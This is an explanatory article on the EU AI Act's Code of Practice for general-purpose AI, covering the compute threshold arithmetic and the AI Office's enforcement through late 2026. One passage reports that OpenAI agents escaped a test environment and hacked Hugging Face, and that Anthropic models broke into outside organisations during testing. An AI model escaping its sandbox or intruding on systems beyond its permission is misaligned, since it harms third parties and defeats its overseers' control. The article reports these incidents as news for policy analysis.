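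The company then tests the model at set points during development. Suppose it has decided in advance that it won't release a model able to guide a novice through making a chemical weapon. If a test halfway through training shows that the model is getting close to that ability, the company has to decide whether to continue, add safeguards or stop. It must also protect the model from theft. When it releases the model, or shortly afterwards, it sends the AI Office a report on the risks and what it did about them. It has to report serious incidents and, in some circumstances, bring in outside evaluators. Other measures include naming the people responsible for risk and giving safety teams enough resources.

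Much still depends on the company's own judgement. Soder and Prović point out that the Code calls for state-of-the-art safeguards but doesn't specify which ones. They also note that the drafters removed earlier provisions on whistleblowers. The final text refers only to the existing EU directive, which probably wouldn't protect an employee in California. The European Commission has since opened a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI providers. Such an employee could use it to report a violation, but wouldn't necessarily be protected from being fired for doing so.

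### How the Code compares with other commitments

Soder and Prović find that governments and companies already agree on most of the rules' substance. The safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, the G7's code of conduct and American guidance on risk management all involve some mix of risk assessment, testing, cybersecurity and outside scrutiny. In their view, the EU is mainly giving legal weight to these norms. The copyright chapter is the exception because it follows existing EU law.

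The Code is more detailed than the other texts, with templates, deadlines and a list of risks to test for. It also has a regulator behind it. In Seoul, companies pledged to stop developing a model if they couldn't guarantee its safety, but nobody is responsible for enforcing the pledge. Britain's AI Security Institute has strong technical expertise but no enforcement powers, so it works more as a partner to industry.

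Soder and Prović also think the open drafting process could make the Code more legitimate than an ordinary technical standard. They cite surveys in which 82% of American voters said that technology executives can't regulate themselves and 63% doubted that government regulators understand new technology well enough. These figures show distrust of both groups, but not that people would trust a text written by independent experts. The process had around 1,000 participants, but that figure doesn't show how many of them changed anything in the draft. Soder and Prović acknowledge that such consultation can be tokenism.

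They also hope the rules will produce evidence. If companies file risk assessments and incident reports for several years, regulators could learn which assessments predicted real problems, and other countries could use the results.

### What they think success depends on

The AI Office needs people who can examine the work of far richer companies, some of which had threatened to delay their European launches because of regulation. Soder and Prović recommend following the British institute, which hired experts directly from large technology firms and leading research institutions. They also want the EU to resist pressure from the US government. They were somewhat encouraged by reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had ruled out bargaining over digital rules in trade talks.

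Their other two recommendations are that the AI Office clarify which models fall into the systemic-risk category and update the Code's technical provisions on a regular, predictable schedule.

These priorities are sensible, but the brief has no estimate of how many specialists the AI Office needs, no timetable for updating the Code and no alternative to the compute threshold. Prović also works for the office whose expansion she recommends. However, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups also warned the Commission in May 2026 that the office's resources didn't match its tasks, as The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) reports.

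### The compute threshold

A model is classed as having systemic risk mainly because it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is only presumed to have these capabilities. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue at the same time, under Article 52, that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the stricter duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

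A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply three numbers: the model's parameters (the values that training adjusts), the tokens, or word fragments, in its training data, and six. The six is there because processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, this gives

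6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25

so the model is 20% above the threshold. With 15 trillion tokens the figure would be 9 × 10^24, just below it. But later rounds of training that improve the model before release count too, and another 1.5 × 10^24 operations of this kind would push it over.

A regulator can check such a figure against the hardware. If the company used 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% of that speed, 1.2 × 10^25 operations would take about 35 days. A company that reported running the same chips for four months would need to explain the difference. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend that providers report both kinds of estimate. They wrote the study as outside experts for the Commission's research service, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position.

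Erben and colleagues also argue for using compute. A developer plans its computing budget before training starts, so the regulator can learn about a powerful model before anyone can use it. Compute also rises with spending, which keeps the burden on companies with large resources. It is also linked to capability. In data on 231 language models, those with more training compute were generally better at predicting the next token. The link is weaker for performance across many practical tasks, and compute is a poor guide to performance on any one of them.

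The link between training compute and capability is also changing. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so a model below the threshold today may be as capable as one that was above it two years ago. Some models now improve their answers by using more compute while responding to a user, which isn't part of training. Both developments mean a fixed threshold could miss capable models.

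Soder and Prović worry about the opposite error, that the threshold captures too many models. They write that the Code's drafters expected the strictest rules to apply to between 5 and 15 providers, whereas the threshold would capture about 33 models. The figure of 33 comes from the research group Epoch AI, which had to estimate some models' compute from their benchmark scores because the developers hadn't published enough detail. The comparison exaggerates the mismatch because it counts providers in one case and models in the other, and a company such as OpenAI or Google has several models. Still, the number of models is likely to grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

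Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, while the growing number of models is a reason to raise it. Erben and colleagues favor raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They think compute works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that regulators should concentrate on those. Under their proposal, the model with 100 billion parameters would no longer face the presumption, so the Commission would have to notice and designate it if it turned out to be unusually capable. A higher threshold would reduce companies' paperwork but require more vigilance from the AI Office, which may be short of staff.

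The 10^25 threshold appears to remain in force as of 5 December 2026. No change to it and no newer count of the models above it were found. Until August 2027, the grace period limits the practical effect on models that were already on the market when the duties began.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce risks. It can also restrict a model's availability or have the model withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The rules for carrying out evaluations and fining proceedings followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

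According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and to use the formal powers when talking isn't enough.

Published staff numbers for the AI Office are hard to reconcile. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports that Virkkunen told Parliament the office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. On 28 July 2026, The Next Web put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people. Three days later, McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. It isn't clear how far these groups overlap. According to the European Commission, the office can also consult a panel of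 60 independent experts, most of whom work in academia.

By any of these figures, the team is small for the work Soder and Prović describe, which includes checking companies' claims about their own models. According to The Next Web, the office and its outside evaluators also struggled in the months before August to get access to some advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos. At that time, they could only request access. As of 5 December 2026, no report of an evaluation under the new powers had turned up.

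The office took its first formal action on 24 August, when it sent requests for information to providers, with extra questions for those whose models have systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes the requests to more than 30 companies as covering copyright, with separate security questions for a smaller group of leading developers. The security questions cover how developers stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and whether they act on the evaluators' advice. These are largely the subjects of the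 Code's third chapter.

Two incidents that summer made the requests more urgent. OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI case "from a corporate blog". That is a poor start for the incident reporting system that Soder and Prović hoped regulators would learn from.

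The Commission then used tougher language. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as quoted by Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. They had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. By late November the Commission had also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response, according to Uuk (2026), who summarises a report by the news outlet Rapporteur in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

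As of 5 December 2026, there were no known formal fining proceedings, corrective measures or fines. The record on political will is fairly encouraging so far. The Commission questioned leading American companies within a month of getting its powers, even though, as McNeil notes, earlier EU fines on American technology firms had irritated President Trump. But a request for information places little burden on a company, and a fine or a recall would be a much harder test of that will. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge the EU to go further if the companies' answers are unsatisfactory. They want the EU to be able to verify what companies report, including their compute figures, because the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations.

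There is also a legal obstacle that Soder and Prović don't discuss. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think the AI Office therefore has no authority over the tests in question. The exemption fits badly with the Code, under which companies should assess risks throughout development. It might not cover Sol, OpenAI's flagship and one of the two models in the OpenAI incident, if customers in the EU could already use it. Cornelißen reports that the Commission declined to say which versions were available there. If the lawyers are right, more staff and stronger political backing would not be enough for the office to act on an escape during pre-release testing.
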